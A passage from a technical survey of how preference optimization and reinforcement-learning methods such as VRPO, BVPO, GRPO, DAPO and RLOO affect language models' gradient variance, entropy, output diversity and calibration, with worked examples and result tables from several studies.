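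With V₁ = 9, V₂ = 3 and a budget of four masks, the variance is 3 if each mask has its own level and 9.75 if all four share one level. The last step, antithetic sampling, applies the same masking levels and masks to the policy and the reference model, so their errors tend to cancel when the program subtracts one log-probability from the other. The errors cancel completely at the start of training, when the two models are identical.

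None of these steps biases the preference score, but noise in an unbiased score still biases the loss and its gradient, because the loss is not linear in the score. DPO weights each pair by σ(−s), where s is the score. A pair that the policy already ranks correctly, with s = 2, should get a weight of 0.12. If the estimated score is 0 half the time and 4 half the time, it still averages 2, but the weight averages 0.26. For a pair ranked incorrectly, with s = −2, the same amount of noise lowers the average weight from 0.88 to 0.74. Zhu, Wang and colleagues prove that the average standard deviation of the score bounds the bias in the loss, so reducing the score's variance reduces bias as well as noise.

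This gives some reason to expect VRPO to protect diversity. Noise shifts weight away from pairs the policy has not yet learned and toward pairs it has already learned, where further training mostly widens an existing gap. The team did not test this argument, and it is incomplete because the rest of the gradient is noisy too. They varied the sampling scheme and reported the effect on variance and on benchmarks, including HumanEval, which tests programming, and Arena-Hard, which measures how often a judge model prefers the trained model's responses to those of another model.

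| Levels × masks per level | Shared samples | Score variance | Gradient variance from sampling | GSM8K | HumanEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 13.5 |
| 1 × 4 | Yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 |
| 2 × 2 | Yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 13.4 |
| 4 × 1 | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 13.9 |
| 8 × 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 14.3 |
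| 4 × 1 | No | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 15.6 |

Lower variance generally went with better benchmark results, but the run without shared samples had by far the highest variance and the best Arena-Hard result. Zhu, Wang and colleagues suggest that separate masks may expose the model to a broader range of data patterns. That would be a benefit of varied training inputs, and it is little evidence of how varied the outputs are. Their benchmarks and ablations did not measure entropy or output diversity.

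### The other method called VRPO

Ye and colleagues use the same name for a method that deals with noise in the labels and in the choice of responses to compare. It first trains an auxiliary preference model, which can be more flexible than the Bradley–Terry model and can represent cyclic preferences. For each stored pair, the method subtracts the loss that the auxiliary model predicts, averaged over both possible labels. It then adds back the average predicted loss over fresh pairs from the reference model. If the reference model generated the stored responses, the two corrections cancel on average. Each label then contributes mostly through its difference from the prediction, which varies less than the label itself.

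On a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this method's responses beat DPO's 78% to 81% of the time, depending on the sampling temperature. On a simpler task, writing positive film reviews, the method generally earned more reward than DPO at the same KL divergence from the reference model. Reaching the same reward with less divergence could preserve more diversity, but the experiments measured only reward, divergence and win rates.

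According to the theory, the corrected and uncorrected methods converge to the same parameters with enough data, and both have the same error from an unsuitable preference model. So if the Bradley–Terry fit leads to a policy that drops a minority's preferred answer, the correction makes that policy easier to estimate but does not restore the answer.

### Leaving out the reasoning

Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer. If people judge only the answer, DPO should use the answer's total probability over every trace that could lead to it. That total is impossible to compute, so programs usually substitute the probability of one sampled trace together with its answer. In *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the variance of the response's log-probability in three models was 1.2, 3.7 and 10.2 times as high with reasoning as without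 it.

Their method, bias–variance optimized preference optimization (BVPO), also computes a DPO gradient on answers that the model gives without reasoning, and mixes the two:

g = α · g_trace + (1 − α) · g_empty

The gradient without reasoning, g_empty, does not depend on any sampled trace, so mixing it in multiplies the variance that comes from traces by α². At α = 0.5, this removes three-quarters of that variance. Mixing also adds bias, because g_empty trains the model on answers given without reasoning. The team derives the α that minimizes the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias, and proves that the resulting mixture is never worse than either gradient alone.

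But the formula needs the true gradient, which nobody can compute, and the experiments set α to 0.5. The guarantee does not cover a fixed value. For example, suppose g_trace has a variance of 4 and no bias, while g_empty has no variance and a squared bias of 1. The best α is 0.2, which gives an error of 0.8. At α = 0.5 the error is 1.25, which is worse than the error of 1 from using g_empty alone.

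BVPO still outperformed DPO. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it won 26.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended instructions, against 18.3% for DPO, and it averaged 62.3% on six mathematics benchmarks against 61.0%. Part of the gain may come from the extra preference pairs that BVPO collects without reasoning. Zhu, Chen and colleagues did not measure entropy or diversity after training, but they found that tokens in the starting models' traces were 1.15 to 1.73 times as unpredictable as those in the answers. BVPO thus shifts half of its training weight away from the most varied part of the output. This could leave the traces more varied than DPO does, or it could teach the model to answer in ways that need less exploration, and the published results are consistent with both possibilities.

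### How an update changes entropy

For policies that train on their own samples, a simple rule predicts whether an update will raise or lower entropy. Cui and colleagues published a version of it in 2025, and Petrenko and colleagues derive a more general one. The simplest case is a single choice between tokens, each with its own logit. Let A(a) be the advantage of token a over the average reward, and let L(a) be its log-probability minus the average log-probability:

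L(a) = log π(a) − Σ_b π(b) log π(b)

L is positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones. Differentiating the entropy and the average reward with respect to the logit of a gives

- for entropy: −π(a) L(a)
- for average reward: π(a) A(a)

A step of size α along the reward gradient changes each logit by α π(a) A(a). Multiplying each change by its effect on entropy and adding up gives

ΔH ≈ −α Σ_a π(a)² A(a) L(a) = −α E[π(a) A(a) L(a)]

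Entropy falls when the policy already favours the tokens with high advantages. It rises when rare tokens have high advantages or common ones have low advantages. In a real language model the tokens share parameters, so the general version replaces the sum with the dot product of the two gradients.

When three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, giving a reward of 1 to only the first lowers entropy by about 0.099 nats per unit of step size (a nat is 1.44 bits). Giving that reward to only the second raises entropy by about 0.066 nats per unit.

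The rule does not include gradient variance. The variance accumulation that Huang and colleagues described adds to the change, but its effect can be small by comparison. In the example where the first token earns the reward, a single-sample step of 0.1 lowers expected entropy by less than half a percent more than the exact gradient does.

The rule also explains why an unbiased, low-variance method such as RLOO can narrow a policy. A good pretrained model gives most of its probability to sensible tokens, so advantages and log-probabilities tend to be positively correlated from the start of training.

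### Reusing samples and clipping

Generating responses is slow, so many programs make several updates from each batch. After the first update, the responses come from an outdated policy. PPO and its relatives correct for this by multiplying each token's advantage by an importance weight, w = π_new/π_old. Weights far from 1 make the gradient estimate noisy. Clipping limits their effect, which reduces variance but adds bias, because a token stops contributing to the gradient once w rises above 1 + ε if its advantage is positive, or falls below 1 − ε if its advantage is negative.

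The clipping limit ε is usually 0.2 in both directions. Because it applies to the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, it restrains rare tokens most when the update is positive. A token at 90% can never reach its upper limit, which would be 108%. A token at 1% gets no further push upward once it reaches 1.2%, and if it reaches the limit in each of ten rounds, it ends at about 6%. The limit therefore restrains increases to rare tokens that would have raised entropy. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps the lower limit at 0.2 and raises the upper one to 0.28, which would let the same token reach about 12%.

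Petrenko and colleagues prove that the entropy at each position stays between 1 − ε_low and 1 + ε_high times its previous value if every token's ratio stays within the clipping limits. Clipping makes this more likely but cannot guarantee it, since a single step can overshoot the limits. The bound is also loose. If ε_low is 0.2, it allows a 20% loss in each round, which would leave 11% of the original entropy after ten rounds.

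Their main experiments trained Qwen3 models on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes everyday tasks by writing code that operates simulated apps. RLOO made one update per full batch. The other methods went through each batch twice in smaller portions, with clipping. LOOP uses RLOO's advantages, and GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. ADAPO is DAPO with an upper clipping limit that moves between 0.2 and 0.32 to hold entropy near its initial level. REPO-R is GRPO with larger rewards for rare successful tokens and smaller penalties for rare unsuccessful ones. The table shows the average percentage of tasks completed on the harder test set over three runs, and the change in token entropy from the start of training to the best checkpoint.

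| Method | 8B: tasks | 8B: entropy | 32B: tasks | 32B: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 32 | +4% | 61 | −36% |
| LOOP | 19 | −53% | 45 | −60% |
| GRPO | 21 | −64% | 46 | −57% |
| DAPO | 28 | +40% | 52 | +298% |
| ADAPO | 30 | −2% | 58 | +102% |
| REPO-R | 25 | −9% | 54 | +7% |

LOOP and DAPO differ only in the upper clipping limit, so comparing them gives the clearest evidence that a bias in the update can control entropy. Both models tested lost more than half their entropy when the limit was 0.2 but gained entropy when it was 0.28.

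RLOO and LOOP use the same advantages, but LOOP lost far more entropy. This is probably because LOOP reuses samples, which moves the policy further on each batch and keeps rewarding tokens whose advantage should have shrunk after the first update. Hao and colleagues' comparison of one and two updates per batch also suggests this. But LOOP also uses smaller portions of data for each update, which makes the updates noisier, so comparing it with RLOO cannot separate the bias of stale data from the effect of noise.

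Higher entropy did not always improve performance. DAPO quadrupled the 32B model's entropy, but the model completed fewer tasks than it did with RLOO, which reduced its entropy by a third. On competition mathematics, DAPO raised the same model's entropy by 519%, but the model scored 43% on AIME 2024, compared with 51% with GRPO. These are token entropies, and the team did not report pass@k or semantic diversity. They did find that collapse hurt later training. Models first trained with GRPO on one task learned the other task poorly, while models trained with DAPO or REPO-R kept exploring and improved more.

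The starting model can matter as much as the method. The pattern reversed on Qwen2.5-32B, where entropy collapsed quickly under RLOO but not under LOOP or GRPO. Before training, that model completed nearly 40% of the easier AppWorld tasks, compared with under 10% for the Qwen3 models. The entropy rule can explain the collapse under RLOO, since a model that often succeeds already favours good tokens, but it does not explain why the same didn't happen under LOOP and GRPO.

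### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's division is a known source of bias, but with right-or-wrong rewards the bias takes a limited form. Let p be the chance of a correct response, and let m be the average of ∇ log π over correct responses. The true gradient of the average reward is p · m. Suppose a program computes each advantage from the rewards in the group and nothing else. Because ∇ log π averages zero over all responses, the average update for one response is

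p · m · (average advantage if it is correct − average advantage if it is wrong)

For a given prompt, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes the length of the true gradient but not its direction, so on fresh samples it cannot favour one correct answer over another. It does make GRPO give relatively more weight to very hard and very easy prompts. In a group of six responses, the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong responses is 2.7 after division if one response is correct and 2.0 if three are. RLOO doesn't divide, and its gap is 1.2 in both cases. Training on very hard prompts tends to raise entropy, because successes are rare, while training on very easy ones tends to lower it.

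The net effect could go either way. In the AppWorld results, the 8B model lost more entropy with GRPO than with LOOP (64% against 53%), while the 32B model lost slightly less (57% against 60%).

This argument fails for the graded scores that reward models give. With eight responses, no advantage can exceed √7, or about 2.6, after division by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If seven responses score 0, the eighth gets the same advantage whether it scores 1 or 100. Dividing therefore weakens the update towards a rare outstanding response, and equally towards a rare response that exploits a flaw in the reward model.

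### Rounding to 16 bits

Some bias comes from software settings. To save memory, common training programs round the model's outputs to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant digits. Between −4 and −8, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.031 apart, so rounding the two log-probabilities used to compute an importance weight can change the weight by about 3%. The error is largest for rare tokens, because common tokens have log-probabilities near zero, where bfloat16 values are much closer together.

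Petrenko and colleagues prove that these errors raise the importance weight on average, because the exponential function turns symmetric errors into a net increase. Tokens should then hit the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, the reverse of DAPO's adjustment. But by their formula, the average increase is only about 0.008% for a log-probability of −5, which hardly explains a large effect.

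In practice, rounding made more tokens hit the upper clipping limit and fewer hit the lower one, although it changed the outcome for fewer than one token in a thousand. When the team stopped rounding the outputs and also trained in float16, a more precise 16-bit format, the 8B model's entropy under DAPO rose rapidly instead of collapsing. Float16 also reduces the mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them, so the clipping fix may explain only part of the change. RLOO, which does not clip, showed no measurable difference when the team removed the output rounding. Some reported cases of entropy collapse may therefore have been caused by numerical error rather than by the method researchers blamed.

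### Quantile baselines

*Quantile Advantage Estimation* replaces DAPO's baseline, the group's average reward, with a quantile K of the group's rewards. When correct responses score 1 and incorrect ones score 0, the baseline is 0 if the success rate is at most 1 − K, and 1 if it is higher. The default K = 0.4 puts the threshold at 60%. If two of eight responses are correct, the method rewards those two and gives the failures zero advantage. If seven are correct, it penalizes the one failure and gives the correct responses zero advantage. Overall, about 80% of responses get zero advantage.

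The quantile baseline is usually noisier than the mean it replaces. At a success rate of 50%, the average squared advantage before rescaling is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the mean. The quantile is meant to control entropy, and the paper gives a proof that a higher baseline always makes the change in entropy more positive. The proof assumes that each response's logit changes by its probability times its advantage. In the exact policy gradient, the softmax also subtracts the average advantage, which cancels any baseline. By the formula in the section on division, the average update on fresh samples keeps the true direction, and in a large group its length is the same with the quantile as with the mean. Any effect on entropy must therefore come from small groups, reused samples or clipping.

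DAPO on Qwen3-8B-Base produced an early surge in entropy, mostly from responses with negative advantages, and the quantile baseline did suppress it. The table shows AIME 2024 scores for several methods with and without the quantile baseline. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, from Cui and colleagues, limit updates on the tokens that contribute most to the correlation in the entropy rule. GSPO clips whole responses instead of tokens, and its row is for a 30B model.

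| Method | Pass@1, mean | Pass@1, quantile | Pass@16, mean | Pass@16, quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 39.7 | 48.2 | 71.2 | 71.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 42.4 | 46.0 | 68.6 | 73.2 |
| KL-Cov | 44.9 | 44.7 | 73.0 | 77.1 |
| GSPO | 43.8 | 47.5 | 67.9 | 71.7 |

Pass@16 was no lower when entropy was below that of the DAPO run. DAPO's extra entropy apparently added little variety. By step 80, the DAPO model's most uncertain tokens had shifted from words such as "wait" and "perhaps" towards stock openings such as "so" and "let".

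In an ablation, the best baseline depended on which way clipping was already biasing the policy. When the upper clipping limit was 0.28, entropy tended to surge, and ignoring failures on hard prompts gave nearly all the benefit. Ignoring successes on easy prompts mattered more at a limit of 0.2, where entropy tended to collapse.

### Variance or bias

A bias that comes with lower variance can protect entropy as well as reduce it. REPO-D, another method from Petrenko and colleagues, replaces the advantage A with A − βL, which is mathematically equivalent to adding an entropy bonus. They argue that this also reduces gradient variance when advantages and log-probabilities are positively correlated, although they did not measure the reduction. The three-token example, with the reward on the most common token, supports this. At β = 0.3, the gradient variance of a single sample drops from 0.118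 to 0.036, and the loss of entropy per unit of step size drops from 0.099 to 0.055.

Among these methods, the direction of the bias predicts entropy better than the amount of variance does. Clipping that limits how much the probability of rare tokens can rise narrows the policy, and relaxing it broadens the policy. However, a higher clipping limit also admits larger importance weights, which adds variance, so the comparison between LOOP and DAPO may be slightly confounded. RLOO's collapse on Qwen2.5 is harder to attribute to either bias or variance, because RLOO is unbiased on fresh samples and the exact gradient can lower entropy on its own.

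For stored pairs, whether lower-variance preference training produces a less diverse policy remains an open question, but it would be easy to test. The six training runs in the LLaDA 1.5 ablation use the same loss and dataset, and their gradient variance from sampling differs by a factor of eight. A direct test would sample many responses per prompt from each finished model and compare how much each model's responses differ in meaning.

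## Measured loss of diversity and calibration after post-training

Most measurements of lost diversity compare a model before and after a stage of training, such as supervised fine-tuning or DPO. These comparisons show which stage reduces diversity, but they can't separate the effects of the data, the objective and the gradient noise, because each stage changes all three. In an early example from 2023, Kirk and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarize text. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the summaries varied less in wording and meaning after PPO than after supervised fine-tuning.

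*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that aligned models of many families and sizes produce very similar outputs. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) classes it with research on similarity between models. Sampling noise alone cannot easily explain that similarity, because random drift among equally good answers would lead independent training runs to different answers. Shared training data and similar reward models are likelier causes.

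### Where Olmo 3 loses diversity

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, April 2026) reports the most detailed stage-by-stage measurements. It covers 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers release the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. The 15 test tasks included summaries, mathematics, programming, stories and contested questions. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 responses and measured the average distance between the responses' sentence embeddings.

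The checkpoints come from three lines of training:

- **Think:** fine-tuning on 2.3 million worked solutions from two teacher models, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **Instruct:** the same three stages, but with fine-tuning on examples from a broader range of sources.
- **RL-Zero:** reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, in six versions.

All the reinforcement learning used a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's semantic diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

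| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of diversity came during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. This stage imitates a fixed set of responses, so the loss was not caused by the self-reinforcing drift that can occur when a policy trains on its own samples. Karouzos and colleagues attribute it to the narrow range of responses from two teachers.

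DPO removed 37% of Instruct's remaining diversity (23 of 62 points), but only about a tenth of Think's. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that in an already narrow model, the preferred and rejected responses are so similar that DPO has little left to separate. Reinforcement learning slightly increased Think's diversity and slightly reduced Instruct's.

Collapse is not a fixed property of DPO or GRPO, since the same method reduced diversity by different amounts on different data. The results also count against the view that a low-variance baseline narrows every policy, because all three lines used a GRPO-style estimator. But an estimator's effect could depend on the starting model, as the entropy-change rule predicts for updates in general. Karouzos and colleagues did not vary or measure gradient variance, so they cannot say how much noise contributed at any stage.

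This also doesn't isolate the effect of data. Instruct's fine-tuning began from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint, so its 38% loss is the net result of a fall to 38% of the original diversity and a recovery to 62%. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), by the same researchers, compares methods more closely. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarize Reddit posts and measured the semantic diversity of its summaries of news articles. They also trained some versions on news, using either ordinary fine-tuning or pseudolabels, which are summaries written by a model.

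| Training data | Fine-tuning only | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit only | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuning on news | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Pseudolabels for news | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

With Reddit data alone, every preference method reduced diversity, and PPO reduced it most. Fine-tuning on news made the methods almost indistinguishable. With pseudolabels, the models trained with PPO and GRPO were more diverse than the model that was only fine-tuned.

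The 93% that RL-Zero retained is less impressive than it looks because most of these models had changed little. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. One exception was a version trained longer on code, whose pass@1 on the HumanEval programming test rose from 1.6% to 66.5%. The diversity of all its programs rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44, but the diversity of its correct programs was 0.07, below the base model's 0.12.

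### Meaning, wording and format

Diversity fell by 78% in both the Think and Instruct lines on PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics. It also fell by 80% in Think's summaries of news articles from the XSum dataset. In story writing, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, but its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Sixteen stories from the base model had as much variety as about 6.9 completely different stories, compared with 2.6 for sixteen stories from the final Think model.

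Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and this format might narrow the answers. Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning and concluded that diversity did not recover. Their figures support this on most tasks, but not on summaries. For summaries of Reddit posts, suppressing the reasoning raised semantic diversity from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. But the summaries became much worse. A judge model preferred them to the reference summary 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%, so much of the recovered diversity may consist of poor summaries.

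### Removing errors and narrowing good answers

As with entropy, some semantic diversity is lost because the model makes fewer mistakes. To separate this effect from the loss of good alternatives, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on tasks with checkable answers, first among all 16 responses and then among only the correct ones. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model. The last column divides the drop among correct responses by the drop among all responses.

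| Task | All responses | Correct responses | Share of drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

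On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety came from wrong programs. On the other tasks, most of the loss also appeared among correct answers. The paper's text gives different shares for some tasks, including 83% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP. The MBPP figure looks like the share due to removing errors (100% minus 62%). All these shares are approximate because the second measurement requires at least two correct responses to a prompt, and the base model produces them on fewer and probably easier prompts.

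The narrowing reduces the benefit of sampling repeatedly. On GSM8K, voting (taking the most common of 16 answers) raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% but Think's by only 0.4 points, partly because Think had less room to improve. In a fairer comparison, between two models that both solved about 49% of the algebra problems, voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 for Think with its reasoning suppressed. The latter's correct answers were half as diverse as the RL-Zero model's.

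Yet the narrower models usually did at least as well on pass@16. On geometry problems, pass@16 rose from 50% for the base model to 60% for Think and 63% for Instruct. TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions, was an exception, with pass@16 falling from 28.5% to 19.3% for Think. Majority voting also did worse there than a single answer. When the most common answer is wrong, a model that concentrates on it is less likely to produce a correct one.

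### Counting only useful differences

Shypula and colleagues argue that a measure of diversity should count only acceptable responses. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two valid programs counted as different if their outputs differed on at least one input. Their score, effective semantic diversity, is the number of different valid programs divided by 32.

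This score can rise even as a model repeats itself more. Suppose two models each write 32 programs. The first writes 10 valid programs, 9 of them distinct, and the second writes 28 valid programs, 18 of them distinct. The second model has twice the effective diversity, but 10 of its valid programs are repeats, compared with 1 of the first model's.

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in practice. Preference-tuned models scored lower than base models on ordinary embedding diversity but higher on effective diversity. Models trained with reinforcement learning also scored higher than models with only supervised fine-tuning, but DPO's advantage over fine-tuning was not statistically significant. Among valid programs alone, preference-tuned models generally produced more duplicates than fine-tuned ones. A preference-tuned model will therefore give more usable variety to someone who asks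 for 32 programs, but it is more likely to repeat a good program when the user wants a different one.

On 100 story prompts, effective diversity was again higher after preference tuning. This result is harder to interpret, because the score multiplies quality by dissimilarity and a judge model estimates both. If average quality doubles and dissimilarity falls by a third, the score still rises by a third.

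A useful measure also depends on the task. Solutions to a mathematics problem should reach the same answer but may differ in method, while stories should differ in more than vocabulary. Jain and colleagues defined eight kinds of task, each with its own test of meaningful difference, and compared automatic measures with human judgements of 105 response pairs. Embedding distance correlated at 0.78 with the human judgements, and judge models using the task-specific tests correlated at 0.90 to 0.94. On questions with a single correct answer, embedding distance correlated at only 0.43.

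Their experiments also suggest that a model can retain alternatives it rarely produces, so low diversity under ordinary sampling does not prove that training has erased them. When they asked three commercial models for a metaphor about time, most responses under ordinary sampling compared time to a river. Instructing the models to vary the creative elements increased the spread of the responses by a factor of 1.6 to 3.5, depending on the model.

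Changing the training objective can help too. In *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained four instruction-tuned models on a public preference dataset. The standard objective reduced diversity in most settings. Their alternative maximizes the policy's diversity while keeping average reward at or above a required level, and it gave more diversity than the standard objective on every model. As with the earlier altered objectives, noise may still be part of the cause.

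### Collapse at constant entropy

The image generators in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* lost diversity while their policy entropy stayed constant. The researchers trained two models, FLUX.dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, with a version of GRPO. At each step of generation, the model predicts an average next state and the program adds Gaussian noise of a preset strength. The entropy of a step is

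H = (d/2) · (1 + log(2πs²))

where d is the number of dimensions and s² is the variance of the added noise. The model's prediction does not appear in the formula.

Suppose a single number describes the final image, and the last step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Before training, different starting points give predictions spread between −5 and 5. After training, every starting point gives a prediction near 5. The images are now almost identical, but the entropy of the last step has not changed.

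The variation between the images fell during training, both in their pixels and in the features that the reward model uses, even though the amount of sampling noise at each step stayed the same. The researchers attribute this to policy gradients pulling the model towards one high-reward region, but their experiment does not separate that pull from drift in GRPO's finite groups. Their remedy rewards the model for keeping entropy high in the features of an image encoder, which improved the balance between quality and diversity.

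### Three measures of confidence

Calibration compares a model's confidence with how often it is right, but researchers measure confidence in three ways, which can give different values for the same answer. Suppose a model reasons about a multiple-choice question and answers B. It may give the token "B" a probability of 99%, because the reasoning it has just written already concludes that the answer is B. Over 50 attempts, it may answer B only 30 times, a sampling frequency of 60%. If a user asks how sure it is, it may say it is 90% sure.

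A common summary is the expected calibration error. It groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 75 are right, the error is 0.15.

### Calibration before and after post-training

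OpenAI drew attention to the loss of calibration in its 2023 GPT-4 report, which showed calibration curves from before and after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report as evidence that preference training harms calibration even when accuracy improves, whereas base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The 2026 paper also blames benchmarks that score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero, because a model then loses nothing by guessing.

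More recent work has tried to identify which stage of post-training is responsible. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows Mistral and Llama models through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The first answer token became more predictable at each stage, and confident errors grew by a factor of up to 13.7. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares methods on Qwen3-4B using the same training data. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. However, the DPO pairs were unusual because the rejected response was either a random wrong label or an empty string.

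*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can also significantly worsen calibration on questions unlike the training data. Smoothing reduced calibration error in every combination of model and dataset tested, with little loss of accuracy.

The chat format complicates these comparisons. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so either the training or the format could explain the results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

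### Calibration of sampled answers

Calibration connects most directly to diversity when confidence is measured by how often a model repeats an answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all base models, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered without written reasoning. Many instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

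Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base and fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version further trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated.

Their explanation starts from the pretraining loss, which penalizes a model for giving low probability to the text that actually follows. If a model gives its top answers 70% probability but they are right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability would reduce the loss. Pretraining should make such easy improvements, as long as the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer. Training for reward does not correct the probabilities in this way.

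A simple case shows the difference. Suppose there are two possible answers to a group of questions that a model cannot tell apart, and answer A is right 60% of the time. If the model gives A with probability p, its average accuracy is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

The pretraining loss is lowest at p = 0.6, where the model is perfectly calibrated. Average accuracy is highest at p = 1, where the model is fully confident and wrong 40% of the time. A KL penalty to a calibrated reference model reduces this overconfidence but does not remove it, and at β = 0.1 the optimal probability of A is still 92%. If DPO's preference labels favor A 60 to 40, the optimal odds are about 5,000 to 1 at β = 0.05, the setting in *Know When You're Wrong*. These are exact optima, so overconfidence can arise without gradient noise.

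Overconfidence may be harder to correct when the starting model's outputs vary little. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that GRPO improved accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning but left models overconfident. Across 64 samples per question, the starting models' confidence in their final answers varied too little for reinforcement learning to favour the better-calibrated samples.

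### Rewards that score confidence

Developers can also reward a model for judging its own accuracy. In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model gives an answer and then states its confidence q. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a reward of this kind is

c − (q − c)²

For an answer that is right with probability p, the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p. That maximum is p², so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the example with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the two answers get average rewards of 0.36 and 0.16. The gap is 0.20, the same as under a reward for accuracy alone. Scoring confidence therefore corrects the confidence the model states, but it doesn't stop the model from always giving the same answer.

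*CALIBER* (2026) compares RLCR with methods that instead train q to match the share of correct answers among all the samples for a prompt. For a prompt with a success rate of 50%, a single right-or-wrong outcome has a variance of 0.25, while the average of eight has a variance of 0.03. Averaging makes the target less noisy but gives a lucky answer and a well-reasoned one the same target.

Other repairs act after preference training. Temperature scaling divides the model's logits by a constant. When there are two possible answers, a constant of 2 turns a 90% probability into 75%. Calibration-aware fine-tuning (Xiao and colleagues, 2025) adds another round of training with an objective that restores calibration. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) treats this method as the closest alternative to its own training method. The paper tests repairs on four models that were poorly calibrated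 after preference training, including Olmo 2 and Mistral.

### Overconfidence from GRPO's division

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trace miscalibration to the gradient estimator. They trained models to state the probability of an uncertain event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. On average, this reward is highest for an honest forecast. One test used simulated events, and the other trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell.

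| Method | Calibration error, simulated events | Calibration error, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model samples a group of two forecasts, 80% and 90%. The 90% forecast gets a slightly higher reward if the event happens and a much lower one if it does not, so its average reward is −0.54, compared with −0.50 for the 80% forecast. After division by the standard deviation, however, the forecast with the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however large the gap. The 90% forecast gets the higher reward 80% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.6. GRPO therefore pushes the model towards ever more extreme forecasts.

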